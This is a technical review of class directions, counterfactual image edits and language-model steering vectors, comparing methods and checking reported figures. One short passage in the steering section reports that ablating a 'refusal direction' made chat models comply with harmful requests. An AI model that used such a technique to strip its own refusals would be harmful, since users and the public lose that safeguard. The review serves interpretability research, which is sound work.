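Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), the retraining method in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), trains a network to do well on its worst group. The best ablation closed about three quarters of the gap to group DRO on Waterbirds and about two fifths on CelebA. These fractions are rough because Gupta and colleagues took the group DRO figures from earlier work instead of retraining their own networks. Average accuracy rose from 89.4% to 92.5% with the best Waterbirds vector and fell by less than a point with the best CelebA vector.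 Ablation requires no retraining, but someone still has to label the groups.

On UTKFace, ablating a separate vector at each layer lowered worst-group accuracy to about 50%, which is chance level for two genders. Removing one chosen vector from all the layers helped, so intervening at many layers isn't harmful in itself. That vector was chosen for its performance on validation images, while the layer-by-layer version uses every layer's vector, whether or not it helps. At some layers, the direction from younger to older faces of one gender may also carry information about gender, which ablation would remove.

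Gupta and colleagues also report a large gain for MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words misleadingly suggest contradiction. This result needs checking before anyone relies on it, because the unedited model's figures, 47.8% for the worst group and 94.9% on average, are identical to those for CelebA. Another row lists a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% and an average of 73.0%, but the worst group can't do better than the average.

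Kim and Do build a similar direction for snow by subtracting the Class Vector of an object's ordinary photographs from that of its snowy photographs, then move activations the opposite way. They measure each Class Vector from an untrained encoder, so the direction is the difference between mean activations on snowy and ordinary photographs, minus the same difference in the untrained network. In a test with only 140 images, accuracy on snowy photographs across three vision transformers rose from 53–60% to 70–72% with activation edits and 73–78% with weight edits.

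The same method worked against misleading text attached to objects. In one transformer, the text lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 48.9%. Editing activations raised it to 88.9%, and editing weights raised it to 98.9%. Removing only the effect of the text should have returned accuracy to about 75%. Kim and Do built each editing vector from images of a particular class, so the vector probably also pushed activations towards the right answer.

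### When a repair damages clean images

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption that an artefact's direction is perpendicular to everything else. Using synthetic pictures of two kinds of bird, they added a green box to a third of the class 0 training images and relabelled those images as class 1. A ResNet-18 learned to associate the box with class 1 and correctly classified only 12.1% of the test images containing the box. After they projected out the box direction, it correctly classified 100% of them.

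On clean images, however, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 40.1%. Images of class 1 birds had a large component along the box direction even without a box, so removing that component pushed them into class 0. The accuracy and F1 score on clean images match those of a model that labels every bird class 0. Such a model would also get every boxed image right, because all the boxed birds belong to class 0, so high accuracy on boxed images alone doesn't establish that the edit repaired the classifier.

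The problem was milder on real photographs. Bareeva and colleagues removed the directions for plasters, pen marks and light reflections from three networks trained on skin lesions, and measured accuracy on photographs without these artefacts.

| Network | Before | Directions always removed | Directions removed only when a condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0–83.3% |
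| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2–79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6–84.4% |

The edit can be limited to images where the network predicts a class associated with the artefact, where a detector finds the artefact, or both. Limiting it this way restored most of the lost accuracy because it left most clean images unchanged. The direction still overlaps with useful features, such as pale skin in the case of reflections. Bareeva and colleagues note that the edit may distort these features in the images it changes.

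The benefit was also small. On real lesion photographs that contained an artefact, ResNet-18's accuracy was 80.4% before the conditional edits and between 80.4% and 82.1% after them. The artefacts probably decided few of these predictions, in which case removing them could not have helped much.

### Directions found without labelled examples

All of these repairs require someone to choose which class, object or artefact to compare. A sparse autoencoder can find candidate directions without that choice. It is a small network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction in activation space.

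Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained one on the final activations of a ResNet-18 that sorts images into ten very different classes, then used its features to edit the head. To suppress a feature with direction c, he multiplies each weight by a factor between 0 and 1:

w′_ij = w_ij × max(0, 1 − α|c_j|),

where w_ij connects activation value j to class i, and α sets the strength. Suppressing the feature most active for churches reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and left the other classes relatively unaffected. In a photograph of a church and a golf ball, it changed the label from "church" to "golf ball".

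The formula uses the size of c_j but not its sign, so it weakens every weight attached to the activation values that the feature uses. Any other feature that shares those values loses influence too. Flovik got similar results by steering activations along the feature's direction, so the advantage of editing the weights is that nothing extra has to run at test time.

Another of his features responds to towers, and the side effects of suppressing it were harder to predict. Accuracy on churches hardly changed, but accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are column-shaped, fell. Flovik suggests that the classifier can still recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, possibly because towers had counted as evidence against that class. On a dataset with 100 classes, where more classes share features, suppressing a class's main feature harmed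 the other classes more than it did on the dataset with ten.

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Sparse Steering (VS2)*, use sparse features to improve accuracy in general, without choosing a class to add or remove. They worked with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its activation with those of written class names. Their method multiplies all of the image's active features by a factor γ, decodes the result, and subtracts the original reconstruction. The decoder is linear, so this difference is

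v = (γ − 1)Dz,

where z holds the feature values and D the feature directions. They add a multiple of v to the activation and restore its original length. Each image thus moves towards its own sparse reconstruction, in a direction that differs from image to image. If the reconstruction is poor, the method can skip the edit.

The gains were modest, at 3.5 to 4.1 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a dataset of everyday objects, and about one point on a dataset of bird species. A variant also looks up similar images and steers towards those with the same predicted label and away from the rest. It raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 61.1% to 77.1% in one network, but a steering vector without sparse features reached 77.2%, so the retrieved images seem to account for that gain. On the bird dataset, the sparse version reached 52.8%, compared with 47.9% without sparse features.

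In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) use a network's mistakes to find harmful directions. Their method needs class labels for a set of held-out images, but no labels for backgrounds or genders. They split the activations of each class into ten concept vectors, then move each misclassified image's activation one gradient step towards the correct label. A concept is suspect if this step tends to add it when the network has missed an image of the class, and to remove it when the network has wrongly assigned an image to the class. They reason that a waterbird photographed on land already looks like a waterbird, so if the network misclassifies it, the concept that the step adds is probably water.

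Subtracting the suspect concepts from activations raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.9% to 63.8%, while subtracting the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA, subtracting the suspect concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. Subtracting random concepts gave an average of 45.4%, but with a standard error of 17.9 points, so the comparison is too uncertain to show that the choice of concepts mattered.

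The CelebA results also show that a repair may reveal little about what a direction represents. Gender is the known misleading cue in that dataset, but the concepts Vitry and colleagues removed were only weakly correlated with it. One of them seemed to represent the shape and length of hair, judging by the image patches that activated it most strongly. Long hair is more common among women, so removing a hair-length direction could reduce errors linked to gender even if the network has no single direction for gender at that layer.

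## Can a move in latent space be shown as a change in the input?

Vitry and colleagues judged what a direction represented by looking at the image patches that activated it most. Seeing the photograph that a shifted activation corresponds to would be more direct, but an encoder only turns images into activations, not activations into images. It discards much of the image, so many photographs have nearly the same activation. Some activations correspond to no photograph. For example, the final activations of a ResNet are averages of numbers that are never negative, so if a step lowers one of them from 0.1 to −0.2, no image can produce the result.

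Researchers show a move in latent space as an image in two ways. Some shift the classifier's own activations and train a decoder to turn them back into images. Others start with a generator, a network that already makes images from its own codes, then shift those codes and run the classifier on the resulting images.

### Reflecting an activation across the boundary

In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced Mirror-CFE, which shifts the classifier's last-layer activation and decodes it. (CFE stands for counterfactual explanation, an altered input that receives a different label.) The method treats the boundary between the source and target classes as a mirror. With u = w_t − w_s and the logit margin m(h), the path from an activation to its reflection is

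h_k = h − 2k m(h) u / ‖u‖², for k from 0 to 1.

The margin at h_k is (1 − 2k)m(h). It reaches zero at k = 0.5, the critical step along u, and at k = 1, the reflection, it has its original size with the opposite sign. If the two-class probabilities at h are 90% source and 10% target, they are 10% source and 90% target at the reflection.

The formula printed in the paper divides by ‖u‖ instead of ‖u‖², so the new margin is (1 − 2k‖u‖)m(h), which is zero at k = 0.5 only if u has length 1. In the miniature classifier, the husky photograph at (1, 2) has a margin of −1, and u = (2, −1.5) has length 2.5. The corrected formula puts the halfway point at (1.32, 1.76), where the malamute and husky logits are both 2.64. The printed formula puts it at (1.8, 1.4), well past the boundary, with logits of 3.6 and 2.1. If u were shorter than 0.5, the path given by the printed formula would never reach the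 boundary. The paper's description of the halfway point and the reflection fits the corrected formula, so the error may be only in the text.

The path follows the head's weights, which are a decoding direction, so it doesn't necessarily end at the target mean, as the two-cloud example showed. With more than two classes, Chowdhury and colleagues instead search numerically for an activation that swaps the source and target logits and leaves the others unchanged.

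### A decoder that preserves distance ratios

Chowdhury and colleagues keep the classifier frozen and train only the decoder. Its training loss rewards images that look real, that the classifier gives the intended class probabilities, and that the encoder maps back to the intended activation. The decoder is also trained to reconstruct real photographs from their activations.

They first tried adding a penalty on the pixel distance between the new image and the original. The decoder learned to return the original with imperceptible noise that changed the label. They replaced the penalty with one on distance ratios, which they call the triangulation loss:

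|x_k − x_t| / |x − x_k| ≈ ‖h_k − h_t‖ / ‖h − h_k‖.

Here x is the original image, x_k is the image decoded from h_k, and x_t is a real image of the target class with activation h_t. If h_k is three times as far from h_t as from h, then x_k should be about three times as far from x_t as from x. For example, if the pixel distance from x_k to x_t is 0.3, the distance from x_k to x should be near 0.1, and the loss is zero anywhere between 0.08 and 0.12. Before the path crosses the boundary, images of the source class replace x_t.

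The last activation holds too little detail to produce sharp images at higher resolutions, so the decoder also receives features of the original image from earlier layers. One module edits these features to fit the shifted activation, and a mask confines the changes to regions that matter for either class. On face photographs, only 3% of the images changed label when the decoder received the features unedited, compared with 78% with editing and 94% with both editing and the mask. The result therefore depends on the original photograph, the mask and the shifted activation.

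Validity is the flip rate on the generated images. Each cell below gives validity (%) before and after blurring the images. Blurring should destroy faint patterns that fool the classifier. C3LT is an earlier method that relies on a separately trained generator.

| Dataset | Mirror-CFE, first image to flip | Mirror-CFE, full reflection | C3LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 79 |
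| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 99 / 99 | 99 / 96 | 100 / 87 |
| Blood-MNIST (blood cells) | 99 / 99 | 99 / 98 | 99 / 99 |
| CelebA-HQ (mouth open or closed) | 94 / 87 | 94 / 89 | 100 / 81 |

High validity is unsurprising because training optimizes for it. The tests also cover at most three class pairs per dataset. The triangulation loss contributed little. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised validity after blurring from 92.1% to 96.0% at the full reflection, but lowered validity before blurring from 97.1% to 94.9%. At smaller steps, both figures were slightly better without it. The main results also report 99% for what appears to be the same setting, which conflicts with the 94.9%.

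### Directions in a generator's code

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, instead move an image's encoding in a diffusion autoencoder. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step. Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) introduced the autoencoder version in *Diffusion Autoencoders*. It encodes an image as a short vector for its content and a noise map for its fine detail, and can rebuild the image almost exactly. Sobieski and Biecek keep the noise map fixed and look for a direction in the space of content vectors, which typically have 512 numbers each.

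1. They take one image, perturb its content vector at random many times, and decode each version.
2. For each decoded image, they record the classifier's score and the perceptual distance from the original.
3. They train a small network to predict both numbers from the content vector.
4. The gradient of the predicted score plus the predicted distance gives the direction, which they call a g-direction.
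5. For every other image, they try 128 step sizes along this same direction and keep the image with the lowest combined score and distance.

The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a model available only through an online interface. A single image still requires thousands of queries, because the results levelled off after about 8,000 variations.

Moving along a single direction flipped 96.0% of age predictions on both of two celebrity face datasets, and 97.2% and 97.5% of smile predictions. For a chest X-ray classifier, the rates were 91.4% for lung opacity, 91.1% for pleural effusion, 89.4% for support devices, 78.3% for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and 74.7% for lung lesions. These rates are much higher than the 34% of class pairs that Herdt and Otero Baguer reported for an ordinary ResNet-50, but the task is easier because each decision has only two outcomes,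 so a prediction can't move to a third class, and because the best of 128 steps is chosen for each image.

Sobieski and Biecek also derived directions from the curvature of the small network's predictions. Moving along one of these flipped 99.2% of atelectasis predictions, so the gradient doesn't always give the most effective direction.

The choice of starting image hardly affected the flip rate. With five different starting images, the age direction flipped 96.4% of predictions on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the visible changes differed. The same age direction altered one woman's skin and mouth but mainly the upper lip of two men, perhaps because moustaches are more common on older people. The classifier seems to respond to several signs of age, and a high flip rate doesn't show which of them changed the prediction.

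### What each approach can reveal

Mirror-CFE uses the weights of the classifier's head to set the path through latent space and the new label, and a decoder then renders the move as images. These images can show what is on the other side of a particular decision boundary, but they are only as faithful as the decoder.

When a generator produces the changed image, the classifier processes that complete image from the first layer to the last. The new activations therefore come from an actual input, which avoids one source of off-distribution activations, although the image itself may be unusual. The search can only find changes that the generator can produce. If an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's text marker and the generator has no direction that removes such markers, the search can't find this shortcut.

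The flip rate therefore depends on both the generator and the classifier. When Sobieski and Biecek replaced the diffusion autoencoder with two other generators, the age direction's flip rate on one of the face datasets fell from 96% to 76% with one and 71% with the other. They also used a generator trained only on faces to edit ImageNet photographs, and reported flip rates of 91% from military uniform to pyjamas, 88% from banjo to acoustic guitar and 90% from cowboy hat to sombrero. They count this as evidence that the method generalises, but a model trained on faces is unlikely to have learned what distinguishes a banjo from a guitar, so some of these flips may come from distortions rather than guitar-like features.

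Other components of a method can also affect the edited input. *Back to the Feature* (2025), on video classifiers, warns that when a method uses a second, more robust classifier to guide its edits, the edits depend on both classifiers. *CLEAR* (2026) splits the classifier's push on a generator into a part that agrees with the generator's own direction and a part that conflicts with it, and adjusts only the conflicting part.

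### Later methods

A straight direction moves every code the same way, whereas LeapFactual (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) moves each code along a path that depends on its starting point. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to output a velocity at every point, so that following the velocities carries one distribution into another. Cao and colleagues train a flow from random noise to a generator's codes, given the label that the classifier assigns. To change a prediction from "husky" to "malamute", the method runs the flow backwards with the label "husky", which removes information about the class and keeps the rest. It then runs the flow forwards with the label "malamute", which adds the new class. It repeats these two steps, making a small change each time, until the classifier's label changes.

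On handwritten digits, 98.7% of LeapFactual's results received the target label, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search through the same generator. LeapFactual doesn't need gradients from the classifier, so a human could take the classifier's place. With the image model CLIP standing in for a human judge of smiles, 70.6% of faces had the desired label after five leaps and 99.3% after 20, with a small loss of similarity to the original. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) applies flow matching directly to pixels.

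Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, combine the two approaches. They freeze an existing encoder, such as CLIP's, and train a diffusion decoder for its activations. For a linear classifier with weights w, they move along a chosen direction v, such as one for hair colour, until the score w·h changes sign:

h′ = h − 2 (w·h)/(w·v) v.

If v = w, this is the corrected mirror formula without a bias term. If v is nearly perpendicular to w, the step becomes very long, and Bender and Morik suspect that some of their edits leave the range the decoder can handle. The move is based on the classifier's own boundary if the classifier is built on the frozen encoder, but for a separate network they first fit a linear model to imitate it on the encoder's activations and use that model's boundary instead.

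Their decoder makes about 12 face images per second, while several earlier methods need more than a minute per image. This speed makes it practical to use the images to repair a classifier. If an edit was meant to change the label but left the relevant feature as it was, they add the image to the training data with its original label. For a hair-colour classifier built on CLIP that had learned to rely on gender, this raised average accuracy across groups from 55.0% to 72.3%, compared with 66.8% when they removed the misleading direction from the activations.

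### The round-trip check

A decoded image is good evidence about a shifted activation only if the encoder f maps the image back to that activation. The round-trip check decodes the shifted activation h̃ into an image G(h̃), encodes that image, and compares the result, f(G(h̃)), with h̃. One can also compare the labels the head gives the two activations.

The check needs a baseline because decoding is imperfect even without a shift. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) trained diffusion decoders on the final activation grids of several image classifiers. They decoded unshifted activations and counted how often the classifier's top prediction for the decoded image matched its prediction for the original.

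| Classifier | Decoded from the full grid | Decoded from the average over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% |

The averaged vector that the last layer receives is much harder to decode into an image. If a shifted ResNet-50 activation fails the check, it may be because no image produces that activation or because the decoder is poor.

Neukirch and colleagues also mixed the activation grids of two photographs. The match after the round trip was typically worst for equal mixtures, which suggests that a point halfway between two real activations need not correspond to a real image. Getting a plausible picture from such a point doesn't rule this out, because Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, obtained interpretable images even from activations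 that mix features in unlikely ways.

Diffusion decoders add random detail, so two images can differ for reasons unrelated to the shift. To isolate the shift's effect, Neukirch and colleagues decode the original and edited activations from the same random noise, repeat this with other noise, and take the median pixel difference. When they weakened three concepts in photographs of indigo buntings, the changes appeared in the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches. Weakening a concept worked better than strengthening it, possibly because strengthening produced larger activations than those in the decoder's training data.

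When Mirror-CFE's generated images are passed back through the classifier, the confidence obtained differs from the intended confidence by an average of only 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points on three datasets. However, its training loss penalises this gap and the gap between the intended and obtained activations. A decoder could reduce both by adding a faint pattern to the pixels that makes the encoder produce the intended activation. A small gap therefore shows that some image produces roughly the intended activation, but not that the image's visible content is responsible for the label.

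### Adversarial and meaningful changes

A change to an image is adversarial if it flips the label without visibly changing anything that should matter for the class. Decoders and generators trained on real images make such changes less likely but don't rule them out. Chowdhury and colleagues judged most of their Fashion-MNIST examples to be adversarial at the point where the label first flipped. An exception was a T-shirt that grew sleeves as it became a pullover. Further along the path, the target class's features became easier to see. Yet 99% of the first flips on that dataset remained after blurring, so the blur test misses some changes that people consider meaningless.

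Bender and Morik use a stricter measure, the non-adversarial flip rate. They train a second classifier from scratch to imitate the first, and count a flip only if both classifiers give the target label. On a hair-colour task, their method scored 42.0%, while two earlier methods, DiME and ACE, scored 20.0% and 26.5%. In Sobieski and Biecek's comparison, DiME and ACE had ordinary flip rates of at least 95% on faces. The tasks and classifiers differ, so the stricter measure explains only part of the gap. It can also count flips that rely on a shortcut, because the second classifier can learn the first one's shortcuts. If both associate blond hair with women, an edit that changes only the person's apparent gender could flip both predictions.

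A decoder can also make an adversarial change look meaningful. Bordes and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a dog to fool an ordinary classifier, then decoded the resulting activation. The decoder produced images of lions, although the altered photograph still looked like a dog. The decoded images showed what the activation resembled rather than how the input had changed.

Cao and colleagues tested whether images with flipped predictions are good examples of their new class by training on them. Their galaxy classifier, trained on a fifth of the available data, reached 81.1% accuracy. They then generated images that had only just crossed its decision boundary, labelled them with the target class, and added them all to the training data, and accuracy fell to 79.7%. When they instead kept pushing each image towards the target class after its predicted class had changed, accuracy rose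 to 82.4%. Many images that had only just crossed the boundary probably didn't yet look like galaxies of the target class.

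## How do class directions compare with steering vectors in language models?

A steering vector is a vector added to a language model's activations while the model generates text, to change its behaviour. A common way to compute one is to take a difference of means, as for two classes of images. But the edit usually comes many layers before the output, and the result is text instead of a label from a fixed list.

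### Contrastive activation addition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes an activation for each token at every layer and converts the last token's final activation into logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. It uses the logits to choose the next token, appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

Nina Panickssery and colleagues published contrastive activation addition (CAA) in 2024. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied it to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. One behaviour Braun studied was a preference for small immediate rewards, such as choosing 10 dollars now over 100 dollars in a week.

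1. Write each question twice, with the two options labelled A and B. End one copy with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient answer.
2. Run the model on both copies and record the activation of the final letter after layer 13.
3. Subtract the patient activation from the impatient one, and average these differences over 250 questions. The average is the steering vector s.
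4. Give the model a new question without an answer. At each generation step, add λs to the output of layer 13, where λ sets the strength. A negative λ steers towards patience.

The vector s is an average of paired differences, so it equals the difference between the means of two classes of text. If the impatient answer is A as often as it is B, the difference between the two letters cancels out.

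*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) reviews several predecessors of CAA. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues optimised a vector until it made a model produce a chosen sentence. In 2023, Turner and colleagues instead took the difference between the activations for contrasting words, such as "love" and "hate". A well-known later example is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues computed in 2024 as the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Ablating this one direction made chat models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

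### The same formula in a different computation

| | Class direction in an image classifier | CAA in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Different images from two classes | The same question with two different answers |
| Place of the edit | One activation, or the cells of one grid | The activation of each new token |
| Number of edits | One per image | One per generated token |
| Layers after the edit | Often only the last one | 19 in Braun's experiments |
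| Output | A label from a fixed list | Open text, or a choice between two letters |
| Measure of success | Flip rate | Change in the answers' logits, or a rating of the text |
| Measure of damage | Accuracy on other classes | Fluency and relevance of the text |

Class directions and steering vectors are both computed as μ_t − μ_s and applied as h + αv. The logit margin also applies to language models if we consider only the next token and two possible answers. Braun measures success by the logit of the letter that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other letter. The language model is then a two-class classifier, and the effect of steering is the change in its margin. More general edits, such as the maps of Activation Transport and LinEAS, can also be used in both classifiers and language models.

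CAA's paired questions allow it to estimate a direction from fewer examples than unpaired images of huskies and malamutes would require. The two copies of a question are identical up to the last letter, so most of what is peculiar to the question cancels when their activations are subtracted. If each activation value has variance 1 and the two copies' values have correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2(1 − ρ), compared with 2 for unrelated examples. With ρ = 0.9, the same precision takes a tenth of the data. In the earlier example, where activations had 2,048 numbers and the class means were 9 apart, 50 unpaired images per class gave a direction that was typically 45 degrees off. Fifty pairs with a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the angle to about 18 degrees.

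CAA vectors converge quickly as the number of pairs grows. Braun found that, for most of 36 behaviours, a vector computed from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector computed from 500. The 100 pairs came from the same 500, which raises the similarity slightly.

The methods differ most in what happens after the edit. At a classifier's last layer, adding a vector changes the margin by an amount that can be calculated from the weights. After layer 13 of Llama 2, the edited activation passes through 19 nonlinear layers, so the effect can only be approximated to first order with the Jacobian. If the answer is longer than one token, each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, and later tokens also use the edited activations of earlier ones, so the edits accumulate.

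Small errors also accumulate over a long output. Suppose a steering vector gives each token an independent 1% chance of being nonsensical. A classifier with the same error rate would fail on 1% of its single-output runs, but a 100-token answer would contain at least one nonsensical token 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The example is artificial, but it illustrates why a step size that works for a single answer letter can be too large for a paragraph.

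Success is also harder to define for open text. Researchers can check directly whether a classifier predicts the target label, but deciding whether a paragraph expresses impatience and still answers the question takes judgment. They usually use another language model to evaluate this.

### Flipping a yes or no answer

Three experiments fall between the two fields because they move a language model's activations between classes of objects or images. The closest to a classifier is the yes/no experiment in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, which used class-mean directions to change a model's answers about neutral objects. The directions flipped nearly all of the 12 answers for "desert", "ocean" and "Bob" (whose prompt described someone who rode a desert animal in Egypt), but none for "prompt injection", which is text that tries to slip unwanted instructions to a model.

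The edit came after the last transformer block, so only a normalisation step and one linear layer remained. This is nearly the same position as a class direction at a classifier's last layer. A vector 0.3 times as long as the activation was enough for Gemma-2-9B, but Llama-3.1-8B needed one as long as the activation. A longer vector was not always better, since at that length the Bob direction flipped only five answers in Gemma.

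The paper suggests that the models' "no" to prompt injection is more entrenched for neutral objects. In terms of the critical step, this would mean the margin starts further below zero. But a direction that barely raises the margin would give the same result. Reporting the margin before and after the edit would distinguish the two explanations, which counting flips can't do.

It is also unclear how much of each direction represents the concept and how much favours the word "yes". In Llama, the desert and Bob directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04, so they can't both consist mainly of one shared "yes" direction. Each could still contain a smaller "yes" component, which would determine the answer if the step were long enough. Applying the desert direction to the question about the ocean would help settle this.

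The directions had far less effect on free-form text. When the models wrote about neutral objects, adding a vector 0.3 times as long as the activation made at most two more of the 12 answers mention the concept. The same strength had flipped nearly all of Gemma's yes/no answers. A high flip rate on a question in the format used to build a direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction controls other outputs.

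### ImageNet directions that change captions

Rajaram and colleagues steered LLaVA-Next, a model that describes images in words, using the difference of means between two ImageNet classes, a direction that could also be used in an image classifier. They averaged each photograph's image tokens at one layer, took the mean for each class, and added the difference between the two means to every image token at that layer. They chose the pairs of classes at random; the main text reports 50 pairs, but the appendix reports 200. The model then answered questions such as what the image showed and how large its subject typically was. A second language model rated the answers for coherence and closeness to the target class, and its ratings agreed well with human judgements.

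The vectors moved the descriptions towards the target class, and the captions included details that a label would omit. When the researchers steered a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza", the model generated a description of a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. When they steered a picture of two lions towards "backpack", the model generated a description of two people in lion costumes at a medium strength and two people wearing backpacks at a higher strength. A classifier might have returned "lion" and then "backpack", which would not show that the number of figures had stayed the same.

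A class direction can also combine several features. Rajaram and colleagues rebuilt their vectors as sums of sparse-autoencoder features, and sums of as few as 20 features steered the model about as well as the full vectors.

Edits worked better at earlier layers, unlike in most of the classifier results. This fits the finding that zeroing the image tokens after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the descriptions. By then, the text tokens seem to already contain the image information used in the description, so changing the image tokens has little effect. The best layer to edit therefore depends on whether later layers still use the edited tokens, as well as on how clearly the classes separate.

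Vectors computed from class names instead of photographs steered the model no better than random vectors. The model can read the word "pizza" and recognise a picture of a pizza, but the word and the picture don't give interchangeable directions at the image tokens.

### Swapping one colour for another

Savietto and colleagues used the swap formula, which replaces an activation's component along one concept vector with an equal component along another. They computed vectors for six colours from synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, then tested them on 60 photographs. For each photograph, they swapped the true colour for each of the other five in turn in the model's activations, and asked the model what colour the object was. The table gives the share of the 300 swaps after which the model named the new colour.

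| Construction of the colour vectors | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probe weights, restricted to the main directions of variation among the concepts | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Class mean minus overall mean | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The class means were the most dependable choice across the three models, which agrees with the argument that encoding directions are better for intervention than decoding directions. But Savietto and colleagues trained the probes on pictures with several objects and computed the class means from pictures with one, so part of the class means' advantage may come from the difference in images.

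A stricter test used 36 combinations of colour and shape in scenes with several objects. A swap from a red square to a blue triangle, for example, succeeded only if the model reported the triangle, stopped reporting the square and the swap left a third object unaffected. Swaps using class means succeeded in 78.1% of cases for Qwen and 75.3% for Gemma, but only 35.9% for InternVL. Swaps using the probe weights succeeded in at most 2%.

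The third condition resembles the requirement that editing a classifier not affect other classes. InternVL's drop from 88.4% to 35.9% suggests that a direction can change one answer while still disturbing, or failing to remove, other content. The tasks also differ in difficulty, which may explain part of the drop.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector that works on average often fails on individual inputs. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested CAA on two language models and found that for many inputs the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, which suggests that the success of steering depends heavily on the behaviour and its dataset. The models' preference for particular answer letters or words explained part of the variation.

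In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering vectors on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour or attitude. They computed each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Steering raised the margin on average but lowered it for about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

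At a classifier's last layer, a step along a class direction changes the margin between two classes by the same amount for every image, so it can't raise the margin for some images and lower it for others. Such opposite effects require a nonlinear computation after the edit. They are therefore a risk at earlier layers, and an average over images could hide them.

Braun and colleagues also compared seven ways to write the training prompts. Some added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some added five worked examples, and some left out the final answer letter. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no type of prompt produced clearly better steering than the others. Nearly perpendicular vectors can thus have similar average effects, so the success of one vector doesn't show that it is the only direction for a behaviour.

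In Braun's thesis, steering vectors made from different types of prompt tended to steer the same behaviours well on average, but their effects on individual questions were much more weakly correlated, and sometimes negatively correlated.

With open text, successful steering depends on finding the right strength. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small language models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts and generated 1.4 million responses. Another model labelled each response "under-steered" if the concept was missing, "over-steered" if the response no longer answered the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. Fan and colleagues excluded cases where the model already expressed the concept without steering.

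As the strength increased, under-steered responses became less common and over-steered ones more common, while the success rate rose and then fell. Averaged across all strengths, the success rate was between 10.7% and 23.2%, depending on the model and the method. These averages include many strengths that were far too low or too high, so they don't show how well a well-tuned vector could work. But the right strength varied considerably between concepts and less so between prompts, which makes tuning laborious.

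The flip rate along a class direction can similarly rise and then fall if a third class overtakes the target at larger steps. If there are only two classes and the head is linear, taking a longer step in a direction that raises the margin can't lower the flip rate.

Success rates also varied with the kind of concept. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters are easy to define and check, but steering them had success rates of only 6.9% to 14.7%, compared with 13.2% to 29.8% for behaviours such as asking a clarifying question.

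### Detection and steering can come apart

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether directions that detect a concept also steer a model towards it. They used 500 concepts and two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, at two layers each, with 144 training examples per concept. They measured detection as the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

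To evaluate steering, another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it was related to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated zero on any of them scored zero overall. For each method based on a direction, the researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

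| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its detection accuracy | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. With sparse autoencoders, choosing the feature that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. A class direction selected for its accuracy as a probe may therefore work poorly for intervention.

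Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect a concept and to make the model more likely to produce text that contains it. It steered much better than the difference of means, presumably because its training includes the effect on the output. A classifier's gradient similarly shows how changing the representation affects the output, and at the last layer the weights show this directly.

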